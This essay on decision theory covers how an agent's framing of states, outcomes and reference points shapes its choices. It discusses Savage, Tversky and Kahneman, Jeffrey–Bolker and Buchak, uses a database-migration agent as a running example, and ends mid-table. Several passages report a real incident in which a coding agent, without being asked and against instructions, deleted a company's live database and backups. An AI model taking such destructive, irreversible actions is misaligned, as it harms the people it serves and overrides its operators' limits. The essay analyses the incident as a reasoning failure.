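# How an AI agent's choice of outcome space and problem framing shapes its decisions

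## The parts of a decision problem and the ways they can mislead

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose and how they ought to choose. An agent is anything that picks among actions to achieve some end, such as a person, a company, or an AI agent, which is a program built on a language model that can run commands and use other software on someone's behalf. To get a recommendation from the theory, someone first has to describe the decision problem: what the agent could do, what might be true of the world, what would result, and how much each result matters. Two careful agents who describe the same situation differently may do opposite things, even if both calculate correctly.

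Most of the vocabulary comes from Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). A state is one way the world might be, described in enough detail to leave out nothing relevant. An outcome (Savage's word is "consequence") is what happens to the agent as a result. An act assigns an outcome to every state, so two acts with the same outcome in every state are the same act. The agent also needs a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome, which is a number for how good that outcome is. Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981) added the term "decision frame" for the decision-maker's conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies in a particular choice. A frame also includes a reference point, the level from which the agent counts gains and losses.

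### A database and two dates

Suppose a small company asks an AI agent to move its customer database to a cheaper server. The agent has a script for the job. It can run the script tonight, or rehearse on a copy of the data first and run it next week. It thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the script has a fault. It scores outcomes over the coming month in points, with zero for the company's current situation. Each point is worth about a hundred dollars to the company.

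| Act | Script sound (probability 0.9) | Script faulty (probability 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Migrate tonight | Done at once: 100 | A day's outage, then staff restore the data and finish the move: 0 |
| Migrate next week | Done a week late: 80 | Rehearsal exposes the fault, done a week late: 80 |

The usual rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. For each act, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of its state and adds up the results:

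EU(act) = Σ P(state) × u(outcome of the act in that state)

Migrating tonight scores 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. Migrating next week scores 80 whatever the script is like, so the agent migrates tonight.

Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, sets out what a table like this needs for the sum to make sense. The states must exclude one another and together cover every possibility, and the act must not influence which state obtains. "Script faulty" qualifies because the choice of date doesn't affect whether the script is faulty. "Customers lose a day's bookings" would make a bad column because waiting makes it less likely. Bradley also stresses that the rule commits people to little, since it picks an act from a given table but doesn't determine whether that table was the right one to draw up.

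### Changing one part at a time

Each row below goes back to the original problem and alters it, except the last, which builds on the row above.

| Change | Tonight | Next week | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 80 | Tonight |
| Add an act: rehearse this evening, then decide | 90 | 80 | Rehearse this evening (96) |
| Split "script faulty" by whether the backup survives | 78 | 80 | Next week |
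| Add lost customer trust to the outage | 75 | 80 | Next week |
| Count a full year of cheaper hosting | 290 | 280 | Tonight |
| Count the later use of the rehearsal too | 290 | 295 | Next week |

The added act takes staff time worth two points. If the script is sound, the agent migrates tonight and gets 98. If not, it postpones and gets 78. The probability-weighted average is 96. Under expected utility, a new act can never reverse the order of the two old ones, because their expected utilities don't change. It changes the choice only if it beats both, so an extra act worth 85 would have made no difference. The new act is a conditional plan, and Savage treats such plans as single acts. In his example, a cook must decide whether to break a sixth egg, possibly rotten, into a bowl with five good ones. If it matters what the cook would do about breakfast after a rotten egg ruined the bowl, "break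 into bowl" has to be split into several acts, one for each fallback.

Splitting a column works differently. Suppose the 10% chance that the script is not sound includes a 2% chance that the backup sits on the same storage as the live database and is lost with it, an outcome worth −600. Tonight then scores 0.9 × 100 + 0.08 × 0 + 0.02 × (−600) = 78. The split itself doesn't lower the score. Dividing "script sound" by whether it rains tonight would leave the original total at 90, because both halves are worth 100. The error was the zero in the original failure column, which was correct only if the backup survived. The correct average for that column was −120, which would have given 78 in the original two-column table as well.

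Lost trust lowers the value of the outage by another 150 points. The gap between the two acts is 10 points and the agent weights the outage by 0.1, so the choice flips only if the damage to trust exceeds 100 points. An agent that overlooked a 50-point loss would have an incomplete description but still choose correctly.

Extending the time horizon by eleven months adds 200 points to both acts from cheaper hosting, so it doesn't affect which act is better. The choice changes only when the longer horizon includes something the two acts don't share, which here is a rehearsal set-up that saves 15 points on later migrations. When the whole difficulty is a conflict between now and later, Bradley suggests a table whose columns are times instead of states. His example is a second slice of cake, with pleasure (and a pleased host) under "now" and the risk of ill health under "future".

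So an agent can safely leave out a great deal, but it must decide what to leave out before it has worked out what difference the omission makes. Savage thought everyone has to work with such simplified problems, and he admitted that he could not formulate criteria for selecting them.

### Three faults

A description of a decision problem can fail by disagreeing with a fuller description, by making the agent's choice depend on wording, or by leaving the agent to consider only possibilities that are false. Distinguishing these failures is useful because fixing one may not fix another.

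In the backup example, the agent could have used a fuller problem that included the distinction, and it would then have waited. Savage notes that a smaller problem should come from a larger one by neglecting distinctions between states. He treats dropping states as a different operation, useful when the agent regards them as virtually impossible. A column that merges several states can still carry the right average, whereas a dropped state gets no weight in the decision.

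Something close to this happened on 24 April 2026 to PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car-rental companies. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, deleted the firm's live database and its backups in nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software, when it hit a credential problem and decided on its own to fix it by deleting some cloud storage. That storage was tied to the live database. The OECD's incident record, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), puts the outage at 30 hours; the hosting company later restored the data. The agent's decision problem seems to have lacked a state, "this storage also serves live customers", in which deleting the storage was ruinous. The agent afterwards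 wrote, "I guessed instead of verifying", which fits that reading, but a model's later account of its reasoning is weak evidence of what it had represented at the time.

A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same facts differently. The best-known demonstration is Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. In classroom questionnaires, they asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read that under programme A "200 people will be saved", while B offers a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving no one. In this group, 72 per cent chose A. Another group of 155 read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under programme C "400 people will die", while D offers a one-third probability that nobody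 will die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 will. In this group, 22 per cent chose C.

A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D. If u(n) is the utility of n survivors, preferring A to B requires u(200) > ⅓u(600) + ⅔u(0), and preferring D to C requires the opposite, so no utility function over survivors can account for both majority preferences. Tversky and Kahneman explain them with prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses from a reference point, and each further life counts for less the further one is from that point. Saving 200 people for certain then feels more than a third as good as saving 600, and losing 400 for certain feels more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600.

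Each student saw only one version, so the experiment does not show that any individual gave contradictory answers. A larger doubt is whether the two versions state the same facts. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, and a reader might take it to mean at least 200. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested this with 1,697 American adults and four scenarios, one of them about a disease. With the usual incomplete wording, people took the risky option in 23.8 per cent of choices about gains and 47.5 per cent of choices about losses. When both options described the good and bad results in full, the figures were 25.0 and 34.9 per cent. Incomplete wording therefore seems to account for much of the effect, though a gap of about ten points remains. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing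 effects*, also found that the effect varies in size with the task but does not disappear, although he resists concluding that people who show it are simply irrational.

The database agent's choice can also depend on its reference point. If the reference point is a finished migration, the scores 100, 0 and 80 become 0, −100 and −20. Expected utility still favours tonight by 10 points, because every score has dropped by the same amount. But the choice can change if the agent values each gain or loss by the cube root of its size. If it counts gains from today, it gets 0.9 × 4.64 = 4.18 for tonight and 4.31 for next week, so it waits. If it counts losses from the finished migration, it gets −0.46 for tonight and −2.71 for next week, so it goes ahead tonight.

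How an agent groups its acts can matter as much as its reference point. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73 per cent) chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which combine to give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. Only 3 per cent chose the risky gain and the sure loss, which combine to give a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750. This pair is $10 better whether the gamble wins or loses. When another 86 people saw the combined options, all chose the better one. An agent that settles its subtasks one by one can make the same mistake.

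Model misspecification occurs when none of the models an agent considers is the true one. Suppose the database agent considers only a sound script and a faulty one, and runs five tests, each of which a faulty script would pass half the time. The script passes all five. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, cuts the chance of a fault from 10 per cent to about 0.35 per cent, and migrating tonight now scores 99.7. But the provider of the new server has scheduled maintenance that will cut off any migration tonight halfway through, however good the script. The agent calculated correctly, but neither of its models included the maintenance, so passing the tests made it more confident in the wrong act.

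In practice, this fault is hard to distinguish from disagreement with a fuller problem. The difference is whether the agent could have considered the missing possibility, and an outsider looking at an incident like the PocketOS deletion often cannot tell.

### When the agent writes its own problem

Any of these parts can also be wrong in an ordinary program. An engineer who writes a scheduler to choose among four backup times may well enter the wrong costs. But the engineer or a colleague can check the table of costs, and the scheduler cannot add a fifth backup time.

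An AI agent may get a request like "get us off the old server soon, and try not to annoy the customers". It then has to decide whether a rehearsal is an option, whether the backups matter, and how much weight to give customer annoyance and over how many months. Tversky and Kahneman observed that a frame depends partly on how someone formulates the problem and partly on the decision-maker's norms, habits and character. For the agent, the formulation is whatever a busy person typed, which leaves room for framing effects if language models are prone to them. The agent also constructs a new decision problem for every task, and sometimes several within one task, often without recording it where a person could inspect it. The agent at PocketOS added deletion to its options itself, though nobody had asked for it. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database,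 Admits to Violating Guardrails* that it did so despite instructions against destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

Unlike the scheduler, the agent can look again, ask questions, and rewrite the problem partway through. There are four main views on what it should aim for when it does. Savage held that a small problem is sound when its probabilities and utilities agree with those of a larger problem that leaves out nothing the agent cares about. Others hold that states and outcomes depend on who describes them, so there is no single correct list for a description to match. A third group expects every model to be wrong and wants a decision rule that still does tolerably well when the truth lies outside all of them. A fourth group, which includes Bradley, treats a description as a tool that the agent should choose for the quality of the decisions it yields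 and the effort it takes, and should revise when it stops being useful.

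## The view that a small problem must agree with the larger one it comes from

Savage began with an ideal that he thought nobody could live up to. Someone who followed the proverb "look before you leap" to its limit would make a single decision in her whole life. She would list every policy for living from now on, down to the smallest detail, work out how each would go in every possible state of the world, and choose one. Savage called this ridiculous, because the task is so far beyond human powers. Nobody can even plan a picnic or play chess that way. (The economist Ken Binmore reads the passage as confining Savage's whole theory to small problems.)

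In practice people leave most decisions until they arise. They isolate a part of the lifelong decision that is small enough to plan before acting. Savage called such a part a small world and the lifelong problem the grand world. He suspected that nobody could state complete and precise criteria for choosing a small world, because the choice depends on judgement and experience, though he said people mostly agree in practice. He tried to work out how a good small world would have to relate to the grand world, assuming for the sake of argument that someone could describe the grand world.

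### Jones and the cars

In Savage's example, a man called Jones can buy a sedan or a convertible for a thousand dollars, or keep the money. The simplest description gives each choice one certain outcome. But the convertible is more fragile and makes up for that only if Jones can arrange a long vacation somewhere warm and scenic. He will wish he had kept the cash if someone in his family falls ill, and he will be glad to have bought almost anything if prices rise sharply.

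So in the grand world, "owning the convertible" is an act rather than a fixed result, and how well it turns out depends on many things that Jones doesn't know. Savage concluded that the outcomes of a small world are acts of the grand world. He doubted that anyone ever reaches outcomes with no uncertainty left in them.

A complete state of a small world can also cover many states of a larger one. Suppose someone cares only about the one brown egg in a dozen. "The brown egg is rotten" is then a complete state of her small world. Each of the other eleven eggs could be good or rotten, so this state covers 2¹¹, or 2,048, states of the larger world that contains the whole dozen.

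Treating an act as an outcome can cause trouble even in a small problem. Savage imagines a person who is going on a picnic and can afford either a tennis racket or a bathing suit. If the outcomes are "owns a racket" and "owns a bathing suit", the better one depends on whether the picnic is near water. But Savage's theory gives each outcome a single utility, so the ranking of two outcomes cannot change from one state to another. He therefore describes the outcomes in more detail, for example as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a brand-new racket while the friends swim. One more step of description is enough for the picnic, but Jones could go on describing his outcomes indefinitely, so he needs some way to tell when he can stop.

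### A consistent small world with the wrong probabilities

Savage set two standards for a small world. The lower one is that the agent's preferences within it satisfy his seven postulates, which are conditions of consistency. One of them rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. An agent who satisfies all seven chooses as if maximising expected utility with some set of probabilities and utilities. Savage called a small world that meets this standard a pseudo-microcosm, and he thought an agent could turn almost any small world into one by enlarging it a little. A small world meets the higher standard, and is a microcosm, if the probabilities and utilities are also those of the grand world.

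He found, somewhat to his surprise, that the utilities of a pseudo-microcosm always match. The probabilities may not. To see why, let B be the event that Jones gets his vacation, g the prospect of going without a car, and h the prospect of having the convertible. An uncle offers to give Jones the convertible if he gets the vacation and nothing if he doesn't. In the grand world this offer is worth

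E[h on B] + E[g outside B] = E[g] + E[(h − g) on B]

where E is an expected utility and "on B" means that the sum runs only over grand-world states in which B is true. In his small world, Jones treats g and h as fixed outcomes worth E[g] and E[h]. If he gives B the probability Q(B), he values the offer at

E[g] + Q(B) × E[h − g]

Both expressions value the same offer, so they must be equal, and therefore

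Q(B) = E[(h − g) on B] / E[h − g]

Q(B) is the share of the convertible's total advantage that comes from states in which Jones gets his vacation. It equals the chance of the vacation only in special cases.

The gap appears in an example where the vacation has a probability of 0.5 and going without a car is worth 0 whether or not the vacation happens. The convertible is worth 3 with the vacation and 1 without it, so its average worth is 2. Then Q(B) = (0.5 × 3) / 2 = 0.75.

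The error does no harm as long as the uncle deals only in these two prizes. Jones values "the convertible if I get the vacation" at 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, which matches its true worth of 0.5 × 3. He values "the convertible if I don't" at 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which is also correct. But then a colleague offers him a side bet that pays 1 if he gets the vacation, in money that is worth the same to him either way. The bet is worth 0.5, but Jones, using 0.75 as the probability of the vacation, would pay 0.6 for it and lose 0.1 on average.

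The wrong probability does harm only when someone uses it outside the problem it came from. Anyone who infers an agent's beliefs from its choices risks doing this, whether the agent is a person or a program. An observer who saw only Jones's dealings with his uncle would conclude that he was 75 per cent sure of his vacation.

Savage's own illustration is more abstract. The states of the grand world are the points of a square with sides of length 1, and the probability of any region is its area. The agent can tell only how far to the right a point lies, so each small-world state is a vertical line. The prizes are zero and various multiples of a positive prize h, whose worth varies from point to point. Q then weights the line at position x by

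q(x) = ∫ h(x, y) dy / ∬ h(x, y) dx dy

which is the average worth of h along that line divided by its average over the whole square. If h(x, y) = x + y, for instance, then q(x) = x + ½, and the right half of the square has a Q of 0.625 although it covers exactly half the area. The two probabilities agree everywhere only if h has the same average on every line, which, as Savage notes, will not typically be so.

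### Whether Jones can check

A pseudo-microcosm is a real microcosm if, for every pair of prizes f and f′ and every small-world event B with a positive probability,

E[f − f′ | B] = E[f − f′]

The average advantage of one prize over another must be the same whatever happens in the small world. Jones's description fails because the convertible's advantage is 3 with the vacation, 1 without it and 2 overall.

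Savage was unhappy with this condition because he thought nobody could verify it without taking the grand world much too seriously. Jones would have to think through the vacation, the illnesses and the inflation to find out whether the convertible's advantage varied with them, and the small world was meant to save him from doing that.

Including two prizes of different worth, each really fixed, can partly solve this problem. Such prizes satisfy the condition automatically, and Savage showed that if the agent's preferences among all the prizes still satisfy the postulates, the whole small world is a microcosm. If Jones added the fixed payment of 1 to his list, he would treat the vacation as an even chance when betting for money and as a three-in-four chance when betting for the convertible. Savage's postulates forbid that, so Jones would notice the conflict without describing the grand world.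 He would still have to know that the money was worth the same to him either way, and Savage conceded that this knowledge again takes the grand world "pretty seriously".

Gaifman and Liu, in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, also arrive at two, by a different argument. Savage's proof requires, for every outcome, an imaginary "constant act" that yields that outcome in every state. Their counterexample is a traveller whose flight may be cancelled. The traveller cannot arrive by plane at a given time if the airline cancels, yet the theory needs an act that delivers something exactly as good in that state. Gaifman and Liu prove that two constant acts of different worth are enough to assign utilities, provided that each act has finitely many possible results. This requires the agent to imagine much less, but it still needs two prizes whose worth it can trust not to vary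 between states.

The condition plainly holds for lotteries, because the numbers drawn don't affect what a car or a thousand dollars is worth to an ordinary person. Savage admitted, though, that he couldn't formally explain why he was confident of this. He thought there was little danger of mistaking a pseudo-microcosm for a real microcosm, but granted that the lack of a usable test was a reason for caution. His optimism seems justified for lotteries but less so for cases like Jones's, because the events people include in a decision problem often change what the prizes are worth. *Savage Revisited* (Shafer, 1986) has a different emphasis and treats small worlds as frameworks that people construct to make judgements.

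### Formulas that survive regrouping

If an agent can't check whether its small problem agrees with the larger one, it could use a decision rule that is partition invariant, meaning that it ranks acts the same way however all the possibilities are divided into non-overlapping groups (a partition). Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, argues that Savage's formula is sure to be right only for grand-world problems, where the state settles everything the agent cares about. Since people face small-world problems, he thinks any acceptable theory must be partition invariant.

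Joyce finds it in the work of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose theory goes by the name Jeffrey–Bolker because the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved its main theorem. The theory has no separate lists of acts, states and outcomes. All of them are propositions, such as "I migrate the database tonight" or "the script is faulty", and an agent can attach a probability and a desirability to any of them. For any proposition X and any partition E₁, E₂ and so on,

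des(X) = Σ prob(Eᵢ | X) × des(X and Eᵢ)

Unlike in Savage's formula, the probability of each group here depends on the act, and the utility depends on both the act and the group. Jones's convertible has one desirability with the vacation and another without it. If he merges the two cases, the desirability of the merged case is the average of the two, weighted by the formula's conditional probabilities. Splitting or merging groups therefore only changes the order in which he adds the same terms.

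Jeffrey originally advised choosing the act with the highest desirability, meaning the act that would be the best news. Joyce rejects this because an act can be a sign of a good result without helping to cause it. He keeps Jeffrey's formula but replaces the probability of an event E given the news that the agent has acted with the probability of E on the supposition that the agent acts. Supposing the act does not change the probability of anything the act cannot influence.

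The database agent can serve as a check. Migrating tonight was worth 100 if the script was sound (probability 0.9), 0 if it was faulty but the backup survived (0.08), and −600 if it was faulty and the backup was lost (0.02). Waiting was worth 80. Now suppose that agents of this type tend to go ahead when the script is sound, for reasons they can't detect. Given that the agent has gone ahead, the probability of a fault is only 0.05, and the probability of losing the backup is 0.01. Joyce's probabilities stay the same, because the choice of date doesn't alter the script.

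| How the agent groups tonight's results | Jeffrey's probabilities | Joyce's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Sound; faulty with backup; faulty without | 0.95 × 100 + 0.04 × 0 + 0.01 × (−600) = 89 | 0.9 × 100 + 0.08 × 0 + 0.02 × (−600) = 78 |
| Sound; faulty | 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−120) = 89 | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−120) = 78 |
| Backup kept; backup lost | 0.99 × 95.96 + 0.01 × (−600) = 89 | 0.98 × 91.84 + 0.02 × (−600) = 78 |

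The answer is the same throughout each column but differs between columns, because 89 is higher than the 80 for waiting and 78 is lower. Partition invariance is therefore not enough to determine which probabilities an agent should use.

Partition invariance is also of limited help, because its guarantee holds only if the agent enters the correct average for each group. The correct average for "faulty" is −120, and an agent that has never thought about the backup cannot calculate it. Partition invariance ensures that a correct coarse description exists, but the agent may need the finer description it hoped to avoid in order to find the right numbers.

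Jeffrey's theory has a problem that resembles Jones's. Bolker proved that an agent's preferences alone don't usually determine her probabilities. For example, someone who gives an event a probability of 0.5, and values it at 0.5 if it happens and −0.5 if it doesn't, can have exactly the same preferences as someone who gives it a probability of 0.75 and values the two cases at 0.67 and −2. Joyce doesn't count this against the theory. He thinks that theories which do yield unique probabilities get them by assuming an implausibly rich set of preferences. He would rather impose separate conditions on which events the agent finds more likely than others, and he remarks that a Buddhist who had extinguished all desire could still think some events unlikely.

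### Agents that are part of their world

Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, prefer Jeffrey–Bolker to Savage for a different reason. They treat an agent as a physical system inside the world it reasons about, and they draw two requirements from this. Richness requires the agent's model to contain every proposition the agent can entertain, including propositions about itself. Austerity requires the model to contain only what the agent considers possible.

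They argue that Savage's framework meets neither requirement. It assigns probabilities only to states of the world, and "I choose this act" is not a state, so the agent has no probability for its own choices. A coding agent that plans to stop and check its work halfway through a job could not assign a probability to whether it will stop. Savage also requires preferences over every possible function from states to outcomes. An agent must therefore rank an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't, however absurd it finds the connection. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, "I will stop and check" is a proposition like any other, so it can have a probability, and the agent can leave out propositions that link rain to nuclear war.

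Herrmann and his co-authors don't claim that this solves every problem of agents embedded in their world. Herrmann thinks the framework needs additions before it can represent how an agent comes to see itself as having control over anything. In the comments on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, one reader objects that Savage's framework can also be rich if one stretches the meanings of "state", "action" and "consequence", and suspects that Jeffrey–Bolker requires the agent to supply more elaborate information about its preferences.

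Austerity also has a drawback when an agent writes its own decision problem, because it removes whatever the agent believes to be impossible, whether or not the agent is right. If the agent at PocketOS was certain that the storage it deleted had nothing to do with live customers, an austere model of its decision would have left out the disaster. Partition invariance wouldn't have helped, because regrouping the possibilities an agent already has never adds a new one.

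### Ignoring what two acts have in common

Savage had one tool for making problems smaller, which he called the sure-thing principle. In his example, a businessman is deciding whether to buy a property and thinks the next presidential election matters to the deal. He would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat was, so he buys without working out who will win.

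The principle, in the form Savage adopted as a postulate, lets an agent choosing between two acts ignore any state in which both have the same outcome. For example, the database agent can ignore the possibility that the hosting company goes bankrupt next month if the outcome would be equally bad whichever date the agent chose.

The best-known challenge to the principle comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. Savage laid it out as a lottery with a hundred tickets.

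| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 because they don't want to risk a certain fortune. Many of the same people prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, because its prize is five times as large and the chance of winning is nearly the same. No assignment of utilities to the three amounts allows both preferences. Savage had both preferences when he first saw the problem, before he drew up the table.

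He saw from the table that tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under Gambles 1 and 2, and the same under Gambles 3 and 4. Without those tickets, the two choices were identical: half a million for certain, or ten chances in eleven of two and a half million. He preferred the half million, so he kept his preference for Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He felt that he had corrected an error. He compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85 because it looks trifling next to the price, until he reflects that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car.

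Savage changed his mind because he had described the problem in a new way, so whether he was right to change it depends on whether the new description left out something that mattered. His opponents think it did, because Gamble 1 is the only one of the four that is certain to pay, and tickets 1 to 11 alone don't show that.

### When lumping changes the answer

The philosopher Lara Buchak has built a theory around that reply, called risk-weighted expected utility. According to Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, its formula is identical to one that John Quiggin published in 1982 to describe how people choose, whereas Buchak proposes it as an account of how they may rationally choose. The agent lists a gamble's outcomes from worst to best, u₁ to uₙ. It starts with the utility of the worst and adds each step up, weighted by a function r of the probability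 of doing at least that well:

REU = u₁ + r(P(at least u₂)) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + r(P(at least uₙ)) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious and gives chances of improvement less weight than their probability. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, the smaller prize and the larger prize, Gamble 1 scores 1 and Gamble 2 scores 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901. Gamble 3 scores 0.11² = 0.0121 and Gamble 4 scores 0.1² × 2 = 0.02. Under this rule, the common preferences for Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 and for Gamble 4 over Gamble 3 are therefore both rational.

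In exchange, the agent loses partition invariance. *Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg, 2017) describes a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2. With the risk function r(p) = p², the gamble is worth (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. If the two lower outcomes are lumped together, the lump is an even chance of 0 or 1, with a risk-weighted value of (1/2)² = 1/4. The gamble then gives a two-thirds chance of 1/4 and a one-third chance of 2, which is worth 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9. An agent offered 0.5 for certain would choose the gamble under the first description and the 0.5 under the second. The gamble's expected utility is 1 under both descriptions.

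Buchak accepts that her theory therefore applies only to grand-world problems, in which each outcome specifies everything the agent cares about. Thoma and Weisberg use this restriction to argue against her. In the grand world, even a guaranteed million dollars leads to an uncertain outcome, since its owner may still fall ill, lose a lawsuit or lose the money in a financial crash. Savage had likewise remarked that a cash prize is to a large extent a lottery ticket. Thoma and Weisberg doubled Savage's prizes to $1 million and $5 million and replaced each amount with a bell curve of possible futures, centred on utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and with a standard deviation of 0.2. They then applied her rule again, with r(p) = p².

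| | Prizes as fixed outcomes | Prizes as ranges of futures |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 1 | 0.887 |
| Gamble 2 | 0.9901 | 0.900 |
| Gamble 3 | 0.0121 | −0.079 |
| Gamble 4 | 0.02 | −0.073 |

Gamble 2 now beats Gamble 1, so the theory no longer produces the preference that motivated it. Thoma and Weisberg looked for settings that would restore that preference. With a standard deviation of 0.2, none of the functions they tried of the form r(p) = pˣ, with x from 1 to 10, restored it. With 0.1, any x from 2.05 to almost 2.9 works, but the person then has to be certain to 23 decimal places that bad luck won't wipe out the benefit of the million. They consider even squaring (x = 2) extreme, because an agent who squares probabilities would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299.

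In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) disputes the bell curves. A million dollars makes the worst futures much less likely without ruling them out, so its curve should have a high peak and a long tail towards the bad side. The curve for winning nothing should have a long tail towards the good side. If the larger prize is also worth only 1.3 times the smaller one, the usual preferences return at r(p) = p² with a spread of up to 0.17. The person then needs to allow only about a 3 in 1,000 chance that the million leaves him worse off than the midpoint between the two peaks, which is far more believable than 23 decimal places. Buchak grants that all such curves, including hers, are speculative because nobody knows how most people with these preferences picture the money.

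Her other answer is that the grand world in a thought experiment is whatever the experiment stipulates. Someone considering Allais's gambles should treat the million as simply good, much as someone considering a runaway trolley shouldn't propose jumping in front of it. She points out that the Allais preferences also appear when the prizes are things people value for their own sake. In a small study by Oliver, 14 of 38 people showed them in choices between health outcomes.

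This second answer defends the reasoning behind the preferences well, but it is less useful to an agent with a real decision to make. No one has specified that agent's outcomes in advance, so it must choose where to stop describing them, and that choice can change what the rule recommends. Thoma and Weisberg add, drawing on Buchak's own book, that under plausible assumptions expected utility and risk-weighted utility lead to nearly the same choices in the grand world. An agent that can only manage a small world would then do better to use expected utility there, even if it accepts Buchak's theory, because lumping outcomes together won't change what expected utility recommends.

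## The view that states and outcomes belong to whoever describes them

Savage's higher standard assumes that there is a grand world for a small world to agree with. Other theorists drop that assumption. They think people construct the states and outcomes of a decision problem while deciding.

Shafer came to this view by attacking a common defence of Savage. Psychologists had spent three decades showing that people break his postulates. Many theorists thought this didn't matter, because the postulates concern how people ought to choose. Shafer replied that Savage's argument for the postulates relies on assumptions that the experiments had refuted. He concluded that people construct their probabilities, their preferences and the small worlds in which they make these judgements.

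If so, an expected-utility calculation does more than report preferences the agent already had. Shafer regarded it as an argument by analogy, which compares the decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance. The database agent's table, for example, treats the migration like a draw from an urn with nine white balls and one black. A white ball is worth 100 points, a black ball nothing, and declining to draw 80. A gambler knows how many balls of each colour there are, what each colour is worth, and that there are no other colours. If the company has run hundreds of similar scripts and one in ten failed, the agent is in much the same position, and the calculation is a good reason to migrate tonight. If the agent made up the 10 per cent to fill in the table, the analogy is weak, and a plainer argument, such as "rehearse anything you can't undo", may be better. Shafer accepted that other arguments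 are sometimes more cogent than expected utility.

The economists Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler draw a similar distinction in an abstract quoted in the blog post *all statistical conclusions require assumptions* (2019). They find Savage's axioms more compelling when the states are naturally given than when an analyst has constructed them, and think it may be more rational to violate the axioms in the second case. The post objects that every statistical conclusion requires assumptions, whether or not it is Bayesian. That is true, but an assumption based on hundreds of past migrations is better supported than one based on no evidence.

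### Choices as programs

Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) formalized the constructive idea as a theorem in *Constructive Decision Theory*. They start by observing that choices don't come with a list of states. People face options like "buy 100 shares of IBM" or "continue to negotiate", and think up the states themselves by asking how the options differ and when each would turn out better.

The theory therefore starts with the words that describe an agent's tests, which are yes-or-no questions about the world, and its basic choices. The agent can combine tests and choices into programs of the form "if … then … else". The database agent's plan from the first section is one such program: if the rehearsal exposes a fault, then migrate next week, else migrate tonight. The agent only has to compare programs, without specifying states, outcomes, probabilities or utilities.

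Its comparisons must satisfy a condition called cancellation. Take these four programs:

| Program | If the script is sound | If the script is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Always tonight | Tonight | Tonight |
| Always next week | Next week | Next week |
| Careful plan | Tonight | Next week |
| Reckless plan | Next week | Tonight |

The two "always" programs between them give one migration tonight and one next week, whether or not the script is faulty, and so do the careful and reckless plans. When two collections match in this way, cancellation rules out preferring every program in one to its partner in the other. So an agent that prefers the careful plan to "always tonight" can't also prefer the reckless plan to "always next week". Both comparisons depend only on what to do if the script is faulty, and the agent would be choosing next week in the first and tonight in the second.

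Blume and colleagues prove that an agent's preferences satisfy cancellation exactly when there are states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities for which the agent prefers whichever program has the higher expected utility. If the agent can compare every pair of programs, the states can be the possible combinations of answers to its tests, so ten tests give at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, states. If it leaves some pairs uncompared, the states have to cover the ways it might make up its mind as well as the ways the world might be.

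The proof derives the states and outcomes along with the probabilities and utilities, but it doesn't single out one set of them. Suppose an agent has one test and two basic choices, a and b. It ranks a first, then "if the test is true then a, else b", then "if the test is true then b, else a", and b last. Any probability above one-half that the test is true fits these preferences. Minardi and Savochkin (2016) recover a unique set of subjective states from the agent's preferences as new information comes in, but their method requires the analyst to supply a finer set of states first.

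The choice of outcomes is even freer. Savage had to redescribe the tennis racket and the bathing suit because their ranking depended on whether the picnic was near water. In Blume and colleagues' framework, whoever describes the problem can always remove that kind of dependence by choosing different outcomes. They acknowledge that it therefore makes sense to speak of the agent's beliefs and desires only if something outside the theory justifies the outcomes in the representation.

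### One operation and two tables

Blume and colleagues use the theorem to give an unusual account of framing. They apply it to an experiment in which McNeil and others asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. One group saw how many of 100 patients would be alive at each stage.

| | After treatment | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
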